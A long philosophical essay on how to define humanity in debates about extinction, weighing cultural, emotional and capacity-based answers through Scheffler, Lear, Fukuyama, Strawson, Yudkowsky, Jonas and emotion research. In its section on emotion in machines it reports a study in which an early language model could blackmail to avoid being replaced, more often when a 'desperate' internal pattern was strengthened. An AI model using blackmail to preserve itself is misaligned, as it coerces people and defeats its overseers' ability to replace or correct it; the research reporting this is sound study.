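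A cure for cancer would be just as useful to later people who lived differently from us, even if we found their religion and politics baffling. Carrying on a tradition requires them to be more like us. According to the MIT handout, Scheffler thinks that taking part in a tradition lets us see ourselves as "custodians" of values that will outlast us. A custodian wants successors who care about the same things, so a monk might find little comfort in learning that his monastery would survive as a hotel.

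### Unfinished business

In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) objects that attachment to what we already have gives no special importance to cultural progress. On Scheffler's account, he says, each generation might as well want its culture to stay the same indefinitely. Knutzen prefers the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's 1978 idea that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it includes unfinished long-term endeavours.

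Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of bringing a worthwhile project closer to its goal. Art has perpetuation-value but no final goal. Picasso supposedly said after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science has progress-value because it aims at the systematic comprehension of nature, and each generation can begin where the last one stopped. Knutzen compares science to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory although they died long before the finish.

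People have reason to finish a project only if it has some worth. Knutzen thinks finishing science would have value beyond its benefits to future people. He imagines a choice between a long future with little cultural development and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. People are equally well off on average in both, so the longer future contains more total well-being. Knutzen thinks the shorter future would be more meaningful and that we would have some reason to choose it.

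Knutzen considers the objection that this is like asking people to form a chain of lights whose pattern is visible only from space, where nobody will ever see it, so that it would be pointless however beautiful it was. He answers that science differs because it aims at something of real value and gives meaning to the lives of people who take part. That is a fair answer as long as people care about understanding nature. If they all lost interest, and machines prodded them into completing physics, their work would be much more like the chain of lights.

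Progress-value gives another reason to care about transmission, because disconnected generations would each have to start science again. But having unfinished projects cannot be part of what humanity is, or humanity would cease to exist on the day it completed its last project, even if everyone was still alive. Knutzen does not claim that it is, and offers his view as one explanation among several of why extinction would be bad. He accepts that it would give us no reason to regret extinction after that day, or if humanity had never begun any goal-directed projects.

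In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (2025), the philosopher Michal Masny argues that these limits come from Knutzen's account rather than from the idea of a meaningful future. He grants that humanity's history can be meaningful as a whole, and asks what would follow if this meaning worked like the meaning of a single life. He relies on the philosopher Susan Wolf's view that a life gets its meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects that the person cares about.

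Wolf's worthwhile projects include creating art, helping others and gaining knowledge. Masny points out that people cannot complete art the way they can complete a building such as the Sagrada Família. Likewise, the abolition of slavery still requires people to enforce the laws against it. Some reasons to continue the human story would therefore never run out.

Wolf also thinks that a person with a meaningless life has reason to start doing something worthwhile. Masny argues by analogy that if humanity had never attempted art, science or moral improvement, it would have reason to begin, and so a reason to avoid extinction. He adds that time has no special importance. If billions of people working together completed science in fifty years, their achievement would plausibly be as meaningful as if it had taken five thousand.

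Both points weaken the case for transmission. If a humanity with no cultural history has reason to continue, that reason must come from what its members could do, not from what they inherited. And if one enormous generation could achieve everything that matters, a chain of generations is useful only because those achievements usually take longer than a lifetime.

Masny says his conclusions are conditional, and Knutzen could deny that a species and a person get meaning in the same way, though he would then need to explain the difference. He could also keep the analogy and reply that projects already under way add a further reason to continue. A novelist may have reason to start a new book and a further reason to finish the one she has spent ten years writing. Masny shows that there could be reasons to continue without any projects under way, but he doesn't show that such projects add no reason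 of their own.

### Debts to past people

Another argument for continuing humanity is that we owe it to the dead. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that letting humanity die out, even if everyone agreed to it, would wrong the people who made sacrifices for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

In Kaczmarek and Beard's main example, a man called Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Most people would say that Jeff wronged Michael by wasting the gift. Kaczmarek and Beard think we would wrong past generations in a similar way if we enjoyed the benefits of their sacrifices and then brought human history to an end.

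In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022), Finneron-Burns objects that it is unclear what realising the benefits of a sacrifice involves, and that the argument assumes, without support, that we benefit future people by causing them to exist. She also denies that we betray anyone's trust, since trust requires an agreement and we have none with our ancestors. If you gave your neighbours a million dollars hoping they would save it for their children's education, she says, they would not betray you by spending it on a new kitchen.

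Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray a trust, but may be justified in doing so because saving the money would be a sacrifice of their own. They see no need for a precise point at which a sacrifice's benefits count as realised, because a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile. About future people, they claim only that a good life is good for the person who has it, even if that person would otherwise never have existed. They point out that we are grateful to those who prevented nuclear war during the Cold War, although many of us would not have been born if it had happened and so cannot say we are better off than we would have been.

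This argument depends on a connection between generations. In Frick's world nobody could sacrifice anything for posterity, because nothing they did would reach it. But the argument provides little reason to preserve any particular way of life. Kaczmarek and Beard say that benefactors should expect us to respond to moral reasons rather than to carry out their wishes. Many people have died for empires and religions that their descendants later abandoned. On this account, the descendants wronged them only if they wasted some good that the sacrifice had made possible.

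### Foragers, farmers and factory workers

The particular version is the hardest to reconcile with history. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, according to Knutzen's dates. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, cities about 5,000 years ago and industry only a couple of hundred years ago. People have farmed for about 4 per cent of the species' history, so if humanity were an agricultural way of life, it would not have existed for the other 96 per cent. If it were a foraging way of life, it would have nearly disappeared already, and most people alive today would not belong to it.

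Each change transformed what people ate, where they lived, what they owned and whom they obeyed. We still call all of it human history, and it would be strange to say that humanity ended when people began to farm.

One way to defend the particular version is to describe the way of life more generally. Foragers, farmers and factory workers have all talked, raised children together, shared food, told stories and mourned their dead. We could treat these practices as Boyd treats the traits of a species. Humanity would then survive as long as people kept enough of them, and no single one would be essential. This fits the historical record much better. But a description broad enough to include an Ice Age camp and modern Tokyo no longer describes anyone's particular way of life. It lists what people tend to do wherever they live, which is close to the capacity for culture plus a few facts about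 human bodies, such as how long our children need care.

The transmission version needs no such list. The first farmers learned to speak and make tools from foraging parents, and taught their own children these skills as well as farming. What people passed on could change almost completely over ten thousand years, even though each generation shared a great deal with the one before.

### The Crow after the buffalo

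When a way of life ends within a few years, the people who lived it may lose much more than their occupations. The philosopher Jonathan Lear describes such a case in *Radical Hope* (2006), a book about the Crow, nomadic buffalo hunters of the northern Great Plains. By the 1880s the buffalo were almost gone, the Crow had settled on a reservation in Montana, and the United States government had ended wars between tribes. Decades later their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to a white friend and ended it with the disappearance of the buffalo, saying, "After this nothing happened."

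In fact, Plenty Coups went on to farm, negotiate with the government and lead his people for many years. Lear suggests he said that "nothing happened" because the old actions had become impossible. A Crow warrior could plant a decorated stick in the ground in battle to mark a line from which he would not retreat. After the wars ended, anyone could still push a stick into the ground, but it would no longer be an act of courage, just as nobody can put an opponent in check once people have stopped playing chess. Even cooking a meal had been part of preparing a family for hunting or fighting. Lear presents this only as something Plenty Coups may have meant.

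The Crow could no longer do the things they had considered brave or successful, and with these activities they lost the standards they had used to judge a life. They still had one another, their memory of the past, and part of their land. Parents kept teaching their children, although many of the skills the parents had learned were now useless.

They also remained able to make a new life. As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed of a storm that knocked down every tree in a forest except the one belonging to the chickadee, a small bird that learns by listening to others. The elders took the dream as advice on how to survive the arrival of white settlers, and as chief, Plenty Coups urged young Crow to get an education. Lear calls this attitude "radical hope", which is hope for a good future that one does not yet have the concepts to describe. In 1941 the Crow began to hold the Sun Dance again, decades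 after their own had lapsed. They learned it from the Shoshone, and it was no longer connected with war.

It would be absurd and insulting to say that the Crow ceased to belong to humanity when they stopped hunting buffalo. The same seems true on a larger scale. If every existing way of life collapsed next year and the survivors had to invent new ones, humanity would still exist, though in a terrible state. The comparison isn't exact, because the Crow had neighbours they could learn from, while the survivors of a worldwide collapse would have only one another.

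### Whose way of life counts

The story of the Crow also shows the danger of defining humanity by one way of life. Many officials who dealt with the Crow believed they were bringing the tribe up to a human standard. A definition that required cities, laboratories and written literature would have excluded the Crow as Plenty Coups first knew them.

A reviewer of Knutzen's article asked him whose business was unfinished, since for much of history only privileged people from a few cultures practised science, sometimes at the expense of other people's projects. Knutzen replies that the loss of a project can be one of the bad things about extinction even if not everyone shares that project. He also rejects the old assumptions that progress is guaranteed, that it passes through fixed stages and that Europe leads it. He denies that hunter-gatherers live less valuable lives.

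His reply is adequate for a claim about one reason to avoid extinction, but not for a definition of humanity, because whatever a definition leaves out is not humanity. We might avoid favouritism by defining humanity as the sum of all cultures that have ever existed. The loss of any one of them would then be a small extinction, as some people who campaign to save dying languages may feel. But the sum would also include slavery and trial by torture, and few people who want to preserve humanity would regret losing those. If we include only the practices worth keeping, we are again putting the reasons for valuing humanity into its definition.

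### Machines that keep human practices going

Suppose the last human beings die and machines carry on what they were doing, such as playing cricket, arguing about the constitution and performing *Hamlet*. Unlike the cultural answer, Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity requires human bodies, so she would say that humanity had ended.

If preserving humanity means preserving particular practices, whether machines could do it depends on which practices we choose. Cricket could continue, but many human practices concern birth, hunger, illness and death. A machine that never ate could set the table for a wedding feast, but the meal would lose much of its meaning, as pushing the stick into the ground did after the wars had ended.

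The machines would have a stronger claim to being human under the transmission version if they had learned their culture from us, as children do. The economist Robin Hanson treats culture as a form of inheritance, which would make such machines our heirs. Machines on another planet that invented cricket independently would have inherited nothing from us. Defining humanity by the capacity for culture would not distinguish between these two groups, and would also include any other creatures able to teach and learn. That definition is too broad by itself, unless we accept that humanity might already exist in another galaxy.

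Consciousness also matters. On Scheffler's account, valuing something includes being disposed to feel emotions about it. Unconscious machines could perform *Hamlet* perfectly and teach newer machines to do the same, but none of them would care whether the performances continued. The teaching would be like one computer copying files to another. If that isn't enough for humanity to survive, its way of life has to pass between beings who can value it.

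### Mourning a particular culture

If what matters is the transmission of culture or the capacity for it, no particular way of life has to survive. Both views are therefore compatible with the fact that ways of life have changed throughout history, but they make it harder to explain why people mourn a culture that disappears.

The capacity for culture explains almost nothing about why losing a particular culture matters. The Crow were as able to create and teach in 1890 as they had been in 1850, so by this measure they had lost nothing. We could say that a lost culture was one of the finest products of this capacity, but then we would be mourning the culture itself rather than the capacity.

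Some cultural losses happen because transmission stops. When the last fluent speaker of a language dies without teaching it to anyone, part of what earlier generations passed on ends with her, even though people elsewhere still teach their children. Other losses happen while transmission continues. A fisherman's daughter may learn from her father every day and still become an accountant, and he may be proud of her and sad that nobody will take over the boat.

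Scheffler's account of valuing gives a better explanation. People who value something want it to continue, and they do not see something equally good as a replacement. Someone who mourns her grandmother's language is not comforted to hear that seven thousand others exist. Such grief requires no theory of what humanity is, and it shows that a particular way of life can be worth preserving to the people who love it, even if humanity would survive without it.

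How a way of life is lost also matters. Latin disappeared as an everyday language by slowly turning into Italian, Spanish, French and others, and hardly anyone grieves for it as people grieve for a language that a government beat out of schoolchildren. Part of that grief is anger at an injustice. But the children also lost a shared language with their parents, while parents and children could always talk to each other during the centuries in which Latin changed.

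## The emotional answer: how humans feel

The grief people feel for a lost language may be part of what they want to preserve. According to the emotional answer, humanity is a way of feeling. If human beings disappeared, nobody would fall in love, mourn a parent, laugh at a bad joke, blush, or feel awe at the night sky. A successor that felt none of this would not be humanity by this definition, even if it were intelligent and descended from humans.

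A being can have emotions without having the full human range. A dog can feel fear and probably affection for its owner, but as far as we know it doesn't feel the kind of embarrassment a person can feel about their job. Some versions of the emotional answer require only that a successor has feelings, while stricter ones require feelings much like ours. Emotional behaviour is not enough for either, because it is at most evidence of feeling. An actor can weep without being sad, and a recorded voice can apologise for a late train without feeling regret.

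### Happiness without longing

The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes emotion central to human nature. *Our Posthuman Future* (Fukuyama, 2002) warns that biotechnology could change that nature, for example through drugs that alter people's moods. His model is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the drug soma gives people instant happiness. Fukuyama's opening chapter (available on Macmillan's page for the book) describes Huxley's society as one without loneliness or emotional distress, where nobody has unrequited longings or reads Shakespeare, and almost nobody misses these things.

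Students writing about the novel usually say that its people are healthy and happy but no longer human. Fukuyama agrees that something has gone wrong but thinks this answer needs a defence. An opponent could ask why we should keep emotions that evolution gave us by accident, especially when they include loneliness and depression.

Fukuyama's defence, in a passage quoted in Walker's *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama*, is that the human range of emotions produces our purposes, wants and fears "and hence is the source of human values". He considers the full range at least as important to human dignity as reason and moral choice. A being with reason but no feelings might work out how to reach any goal, but on this view it would have no goals of its own. Changing people's emotions would also change the standard they used to judge the change, which would explain why the people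 in Huxley's novel have no complaints.

The argument supports the claim that a successor needs some emotions, but it doesn't show that those emotions must be human. Beings with different feelings would have different values, and Fukuyama would still have to explain why we should keep ours.

The objection that our emotions evolved only as a means to an end is weaker than it looks. In the online discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one contributor compares human values to the 8,000 parts of the formula that the chess computer Deep Blue used to judge positions. The parts were only a means of winning, so a programmer who knew the aim could replace them. Another contributor replies that if Deep Blue had enjoyed those parts whether or not it won, losing them would have been a disaster for it. Similarly, love may have evolved because it helped our ancestors raise children, but that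 is not why people love each other.

Fukuyama treats emotion as only one part of the human essence, which he calls "Factor X." Walker quotes him as saying that it cannot be reduced to emotions, reason, language or any other single quality, because it consists of all of them together. A review in The Christian Century criticizes even this list as too thin, citing faith, hope and love. We usually count hope and love as emotions, but they can also be commitments that last when the feeling fades, as when a father who feels only tired gets up for his child for the fourth time in a night.

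### Resentment and gratitude

Another argument starts from the role emotions play between people. In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson discusses "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. These are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference others show us. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will normally resent it only if he did it out of contempt.

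We suspend these attitudes towards some people, such as very young children or people with severe psychosis. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, treating them as people to manage, train or cure. He says we can fight such a person but not quarrel with them. Quarrelling requires each side to think that the other could owe it an apology.

In the debate about free will, some philosophers thought we should give up resentment if earlier events fix everything people do (determinism). Strawson replied that our commitment to ordinary relationships is too deep for a theory to dislodge. The Open University's *New light on compatibilist versus incompatibilist debate* describes his picture of a world in which everyone took the objective attitude to everyone else. People there would no longer relate to one another as human beings in his sense, although the species would continue.

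We can test what emotions contribute to human life by imagining a world where people take only what Strawson calls the objective attitude toward each other. The result is disturbing. Doctors could still treat patients and engineers could still build bridges, but nobody could forgive a friend. Some emotion would remain, since Strawson allows that the objective attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love. Parents, for example, love newborn babies without holding them responsible for anything.

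We may also not need all of these emotions. Some Buddhists and Stoics have tried to overcome anger altogether, and nobody thinks that those who succeeded stopped being human. Strawson's argument is much stronger against losing all the reactive attitudes at once than against losing resentment alone. It also doesn't limit these attitudes to our species. Visitors from another planet who could feel hurt by a broken promise and accept an apology could take part in the relationships he describes.

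### A mind that lacks only boredom

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of artificial intelligence, argues that losing one feature of human minds could remove almost all the value from a future. In *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009), he imagines a mind with nearly all our values but no boredom, meaning our desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.

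He adds two similar cases. One mind enjoys the feelings of making a discovery, finding a perfect lover and helping a friend, but doesn't care whether any of these things really happened. The other makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys the discoveries.

Yudkowsky thinks that some of our values, though not all, contribute to the value of a future more like factors in a product than terms in a sum. Losing one of ten equal terms would leave nine-tenths of the total, but reducing one of ten factors to zero would leave nothing.

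Yudkowsky disputes the claim that any intelligent being would develop boredom because exploring is useful. He argues that exploration eventually stops being useful. A machine optimizing for the best result will try alternatives for as long as the search is likely to be worthwhile, and then repeat the best one it has found. Human boredom is different because we want novelty for its own sake.

Several contributors to *What is human morals and metamorals?* were not convinced. One argued that if a creature with about our brain power keeps repeating itself, it is probably stuck with a solution that is only better than the nearest alternatives. Another suggested that evolution might more easily produce a creature that never stops exploring than one that explores for a while and stops. A third rated how likely an intelligent alien species would be to have certain feelings, giving high for something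 like pleasure and pain, medium for boredom and low for humour. For a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, the ratings were medium, low and low. These were guesses, and another contributor complained that they came without arguments.

The example also depends on our reaction to it. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good could say that the replayed experience is as good the billionth time as the first, and that it seems worse only because we would find it dull. Yudkowsky accepts that he is judging by human standards. He thinks we have no others, and that even people who want a strange and wonderful future are expressing a human preference.

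He would still welcome successors who felt differently from us, even a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he could not begin to share. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would be worst, and he thinks aliens who had them could be our friends. He therefore treats boredom and sympathy as sources of value, which gives little support to defining humanity by our particular emotions.

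### Likeness to human experience

*Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible, sets a stricter standard. It values the experiences of animals and other beings only insofar as they resemble human experience. The essay begins with the difficulty of telling whether a very unfamiliar being is happy. If being happy meant getting what it was built to pursue, a machine that turned the universe into paperclips would be happy, and perhaps so would an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain".

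In reply, a commenter imagines a species that has never had humour. If one member invented it, many others would see no value in it, because it would be unlike anything they had felt. The commenter thinks they would be wrong, and that we could be wrong about alien feelings in the same way. The author answers that humour happens to be valuable to humans, that a world in which it wasn't would be acceptable, and that nobody could show that the humourless species was objectively mistaken.

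The commenter then changes the example from humour to torture. If an alien species experienced nothing like what a human feels under torture, then by the author's standard it would have no reason to think our agony was bad. Most people find this much harder to accept than the case of humour. The victim would still be in agony even if we said that the aliens' values merely differ from ours.

Likeness to humans is more useful as evidence of what an animal feels than as a test of whether the feeling is good. When electrical stimulation makes a rat press a lever again and again, we can reasonably infer that it enjoys the stimulation, because the relevant parts of its brain work much as ours do. The commenter accepts this use of likeness but sees no reason to assume that an experience must resemble ours to be good.

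The standard also has an ugly consequence for humans, which the author admits but is reluctant to accept. If consciousness is similarity to one's own mind, an American would have to regard someone in sub-Saharan Africa as less conscious than another American. Such judgements have done great harm. Fukuyama points out that African Americans and women had no political rights in 1776 because people believed they lacked intelligence or "the right emotional characteristics".

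### Do all humans feel the same emotions?

If humanity is defined by how humans feel, people everywhere should feel in similar ways. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen tested this in Papua New Guinea among the Fore, who had little contact with outsiders. For *Constants across Cultures in the Face and Emotion* (1971), they read short stories to 189 adults and 130 children and asked them to match each story to a photograph of a face. People mostly chose the face the researchers expected, although the adults had trouble telling fear from surprise. Having only three photographs to choose from, or two for children, made agreement easier.

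Later researchers used far more data. *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), by Alan Cowen and colleagues, used a computer model to classify faces in six million videos from 144 countries. The team looked at which expressions appeared in which situations, such as weddings, fireworks and sports. About 70 per cent of the pattern was the same across twelve world regions. But the model had learned its labels from English speakers in India, so the study is stronger evidence that people make similar faces in similar situations than it is of what they were feeling.

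Words for emotions vary more. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues, in *Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure* (2019), compared 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages. They looked for single words that cover two concepts, assuming that speakers see those concepts as similar. Persian has a word that means both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that means both grief and anxiety. The patterns differed widely between language families, but all of them distinguished pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones and calm emotions from agitated ones.

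The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett concludes that people are not born with separate circuits for anger, fear and sadness. Her theory is that the brain constructs each emotion by using concepts learned from other people to interpret signals from the body. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review she wrote with four colleagues, reports that adults scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when angry, and also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. She and Maria Gendron also asked Himba villagers in Namibia to sort photographs of faces into piles however they liked. The piles did not match the standard emotions, and the villagers often described a face by what the person was doing, such as laughing or looking at something.

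This evidence is a serious problem for the view that all people have the same fixed set of emotions by nature, but it doesn't show that a Himba mother grieves for a child any less than a mother in Boston. A face is only one sign of emotion, and two languages can divide up the same feelings differently. If Barrett is right, though, much of the human emotional range depends on culture and can change as ways of life change. The states all people clearly share are more basic, such as feeling good or bad and being calm or agitated, and other animals probably share them too.

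### Grief and play in other mammals

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued that mammals have seven basic emotional systems in the older parts of the brain, which he called seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic (or grief) and play. He found that young rats make high-pitched chirps when they play and when someone tickles them, and that they come back for more. Rats still play after surgeons remove the cortex, the outer layer of the brain.

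Some animals also respond to one another's distress. In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with a cage-mate trapped in a narrow tube. Over several days, 23 of the 30 rats learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions where the tube was empty or held a toy. When a second tube held chocolate, the rats usually opened both and left some chocolate for the other rat. Critics suggested that the rats were looking for company rather than acting out of sympathy.

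The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks a circuit that detects danger and makes an animal freeze is not the same as the feeling of fear, and that researchers confuse the two when they call it a fear circuit. We can't ask a rat what it feels. But rats have brains built on the same plan as ours, and people who act in similar ways say they feel something, so it is reasonable to think rats do too.

The emotional answer therefore has a problem whichever emotions it uses to define humanity. If feelings such as fear, attachment and pleasure in play are enough, many animals already have humanity, and it could survive in a colony of rats after the last human being died. Requiring shame about a lie or awe at the size of the universe excludes rats, but these emotions depend on ideas that people learn.

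### Humans who feel less

People also vary in how much they feel. A patient known as S.M. has a rare disease that destroyed her amygdalae, two small structures deep in the brain that help produce fear. Researchers took her to a pet shop with snakes and to a haunted house, and she showed curiosity and excitement but no fear. Yet she panicked when they had her breathe air high in carbon dioxide, so she had not lost fear completely. Many people have alexithymia, difficulty recognising and describing their own emotions.

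All of them are human. A defender of the emotional answer can reply that the definition applies to humanity as a whole and not to each member, just as an orchestra needs violins though the trumpeter doesn't play one. This is fair, but it means we can't use the definition to decide who belongs to humanity. For that, the defender will probably have to return to descent.

Suppose instead that everyone's feelings became fainter. In an extract published by Macmillan, Fukuyama warns that medicine may offer freedom from depression together with "freedom from creativity or spirit". Some people who take antidepressants say that their emotions feel blunted. But depression can leave people unable to enjoy food, music or their own children, and a drug that lifts it may restore feelings they had lost. If everyone became slightly less anxious and slightly less joyful, few of us would say that humanity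 had ended. The answer is less clear if nobody could feel anything stronger than mild interest. Many people would probably say that humanity had survived but had lost most of what made it worth preserving.

### Hatred and cruelty

People who say they would miss human emotions usually mention love and laughter, but hatred, envy and pleasure in cruelty are human emotions too. If humanity means the full range of human emotions, a world without hatred would be less human than ours.

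Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, accepts part of this. He argues that our good traits depend on our bad ones, so people who were never violent or aggressive could not defend themselves, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. He concludes that nobody can predict what else would change if we removed one of these traits.

This is a good reason for caution, since we know little about how a drug that stopped jealousy would affect attachment. But the claim about love is too strong. If love depended so closely on jealousy, the most jealous husbands would be the most loving, and many of them don't seem to be.

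People in *What is human morals and metamorals?* had a similar argument about hatred of outsiders. One said it was a product of evolution that most of those present would gladly give up. Another asked whether they would also give up their special care for family and friends, and the first replied that caring for friends does not require hating strangers. But he conceded that people find it hard to make a great effort against a large problem without a villain to hate. A third was willing to lose romantic love as well, as long as affection and tenderness remained.

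A trait can be typical of humanity without making humanity worth preserving. Hatred may be as typical of humans as love, but hardly anyone wants to save humanity so that hatred can continue. If people slowly stopped hating one another over the next thousand years, we would say humanity had improved, not ended. Humanity therefore doesn't need the full range of human emotions.

### Contentment without reason or culture

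The isolation test checks whether emotion would be sufficient for humanity. Suppose the virus in Finneron-Burns's example destroyed reason and culture but left people content. They would live in warm valleys with plenty of fruit. They would play, sleep beside one another, look after their children and cry when one of them died.

This would be a far better outcome than extinction for anyone who cares about happy lives. But it resembles the planet of contented dolphins, and most people who think humanity ended with the virus would probably still think so after learning that its victims were cheerful. If humanity seems to have survived, that may be because the creatures look like us and are our descendants.

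A defender could object that these people don't have the human range of emotions. You can't be ashamed of breaking a promise if you don't understand promises, and much of what we find funny depends on language. Even grief changes when a widow can think about the holiday she and her husband had planned for next year. This is a good objection, but it means the emotional answer has to include reason and culture after all, because many of our emotions are partly made of thoughts.

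### Emotion in machines

Walker notes that in 2002 Fukuyama thought machines would probably come very close to human intelligence, but could not see how they would ever acquire human emotions. Researchers have since found something in language models, the systems behind chatbots, that serves some of the functions of emotions.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had their model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of activity inside the model that went with each emotion. The same patterns appeared in other situations where those emotions would fit. For example, when a user reported taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker.

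The researchers then changed the strength of the patterns. In a test where an early version of the model could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more likely, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less likely. The patterns therefore affect what the model does, much as desperation affects what people do. The researchers call the patterns "functional emotions" and say the patterns do not show that the model feels anything.

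That caution is justified because the model learned from an enormous amount of human writing. An internal representation of fear helps it predict what a frightened character will say next, but it could represent fear without feeling it, just as a computer can simulate a storm without getting anything wet. The model also lacks the racing heart, stress hormones and other bodily responses involved in human fear.

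Functionalist philosophers would reply that fear is whatever plays the role of fear, so a system with something that plays that whole role would really be afraid. On that view, the painkiller and blackmail tests show that the model has part of what fear requires. Other philosophers think a system could have something that plays the whole role and still feel nothing. The experiment can't show which side is right, because both expect the same behaviour.

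The uploads have a better claim to feeling than a language model does, because they would reproduce the processes of a brain that felt. But an upload weeping at its mother's funeral would convince only people who already believed that a computer can be sad. A machine might also be conscious and still lack many human emotions. Walker asks about machines like Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, that would have experiences but no anger, shame or pride. Under the strict version of the emotional answer, these machines would not count as humanity, even if they enjoyed their existence.

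Strawson's reactive attitudes won't tell us which machines have feelings either. People already swear at printers, and some of them thank their chatbots.

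## The capacity answer: what humans can do, whoever does it

According to the capacity view, humanity is a set of abilities and achievements, such as reasoning, science, art and moral judgement, and it survives as long as someone has them. *Homo sapiens* is the only species that we know of with the full set, but on this view uploads, conscious machines or another species could have it too. A being's abilities are often easier to find out than its feelings. For example, we can check a machine's proof of a new theorem without knowing whether the machine enjoyed the work.

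Abilities are a better basis for defining humanity than achievements. A library sealed in a salt mine would contain many human achievements, but, like the genome disc, it would not be humanity. People who lived 100,000 years ago never learned algebra, but they presumably could have if someone had taught them, and we count them as part of humanity.

### Which abilities?

People who value humanity for its abilities disagree about which ones matter. Finneron-Burns quotes a long list from Frick, which includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, a sense of history, and the ability to produce and appreciate art, music and science. Frick calls these capacities unique to humanity. They would no longer be unique if we discovered another species that had them, but it is hard to see why that would make our music less valuable.

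Bostrom's definition requires only intelligence, but Ord puts morality first. He says he defines humanity in terms of human beings only because we know of no other beings that respond to moral reasons and can "decide to do what is best". He thinks that without them, nothing in the world would push towards justice. A brilliant species that never saw another creature's pain as a reason to act would be intelligent enough for Bostrom's definition, but Ord would have no reason to include it.

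The philosopher Derek Parfit gave another list in 1984, when he described a group of people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness. They care about what Parfit, borrowing a phrase from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, calls the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a just worldwide community. They think extinction would be extremely bad because the highest achievements of these kinds are still centuries away. Because the list is of achievements rather than abilities, a population that could do science but had lost interest in it would disappoint them almost as much as extinction.

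Some transhumanists name only one capacity, the ability to change. The critic Adam Kirsch's American Scholar essay *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil as saying that what will remain human in a world of advanced technology is our drive to go beyond our limitations. By this standard, leaving *Homo sapiens* behind would be very human. Oddly, the standard also implies that if people became wise and contented and decided they had changed enough, they would no longer be humanity.

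### Jonas on responsibility

The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) considered the capacity for responsibility the decisive human characteristic. He wanted to explain why we have duties to future generations, and he thought an explanation based on rights would fail because people who do not exist yet cannot claim rights or do anything for us in return. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) reconstructs his argument from *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) and a later book.

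Jonas says we can be responsible for any living thing that is vulnerable and in our power. His clearest example is a newborn baby, who makes a demand on the adults nearby just by breathing. Responsibility also requires someone who can recognise the demand and put it before their own interests. Jonas says that, as far as we know, only human beings can do this, so responsibility would disappear from the world if they died out. He concludes that anyone with the capacity for responsibility must make sure that others will have it later.

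Jonas thinks we owe this to the "Idea of Man" rather than to future individuals. *The Threat of Extinction and the Value of Humanity* (2024), a conference paper, contrasts his argument with those that depend on creating happy people or on the final value of humanity. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1980) tells us to act in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". The word "genuine" matters because he also requires future people to be free to act against their own interests, so a population that survived but could only follow its appetites would not be enough.

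The argument is weakest where it moves from having a capacity to having a duty to pass it on. Someone who can make promises ought to keep the ones she makes, but she doesn't have to ensure that there will always be people who make them. Jonas would reply that a world in which things can have value is better than one in which nothing can, and that this possibility has a claim on anyone able to respond to it. That reply depends on his belief that existence as such is better than nothingness. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that his main support for this belief is our reaction to a newborn, which some people may not share.

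Jonas would probably not have accepted a machine as a suitable heir to humanity, even if it could take responsibility. As Chernilo (2017) explains in *Responsibility*, Jonas bases ethics on living nature. He thinks every organism values its own continued existence, and his model for responsibility is the care parents give their young. He also wants to keep open the possibilities that come "with the existence of the species as such". He therefore holds only part of the capacity view. Responsibility makes human survival a duty for him, but he doesn't separate it from the living creatures who have it.

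### What the capacity view explains

The best evidence for the capacity view is the case of the virus that destroys reason, which seems as bad as extinction. The capacity view explains this directly, because it defines humanity by the abilities that the virus destroys, while the biological answer needs a further explanation. Finneron-Burns points out that the people Parfit describes should not prefer the virus to extinction, since either would end human achievement.

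The view also explains why we react differently when the species evolves into something better. Few people would call the outcome of Torres's story of *Gedanken experimentus* a catastrophe, and on this view that is because nothing on any of the lists is lost.

Finneron-Burns thinks a species that evolved from ours would probably have greater capacities than we do because of "the way evolution works". This is too optimistic, because evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, and one of her own examples is a population that evolves to be very numerous and unintelligent. But the two cases together support the capacity view. In both, one species gradually turns into another, yet we welcome the first change and dread the second, and the reason seems to be what the descendants can do.

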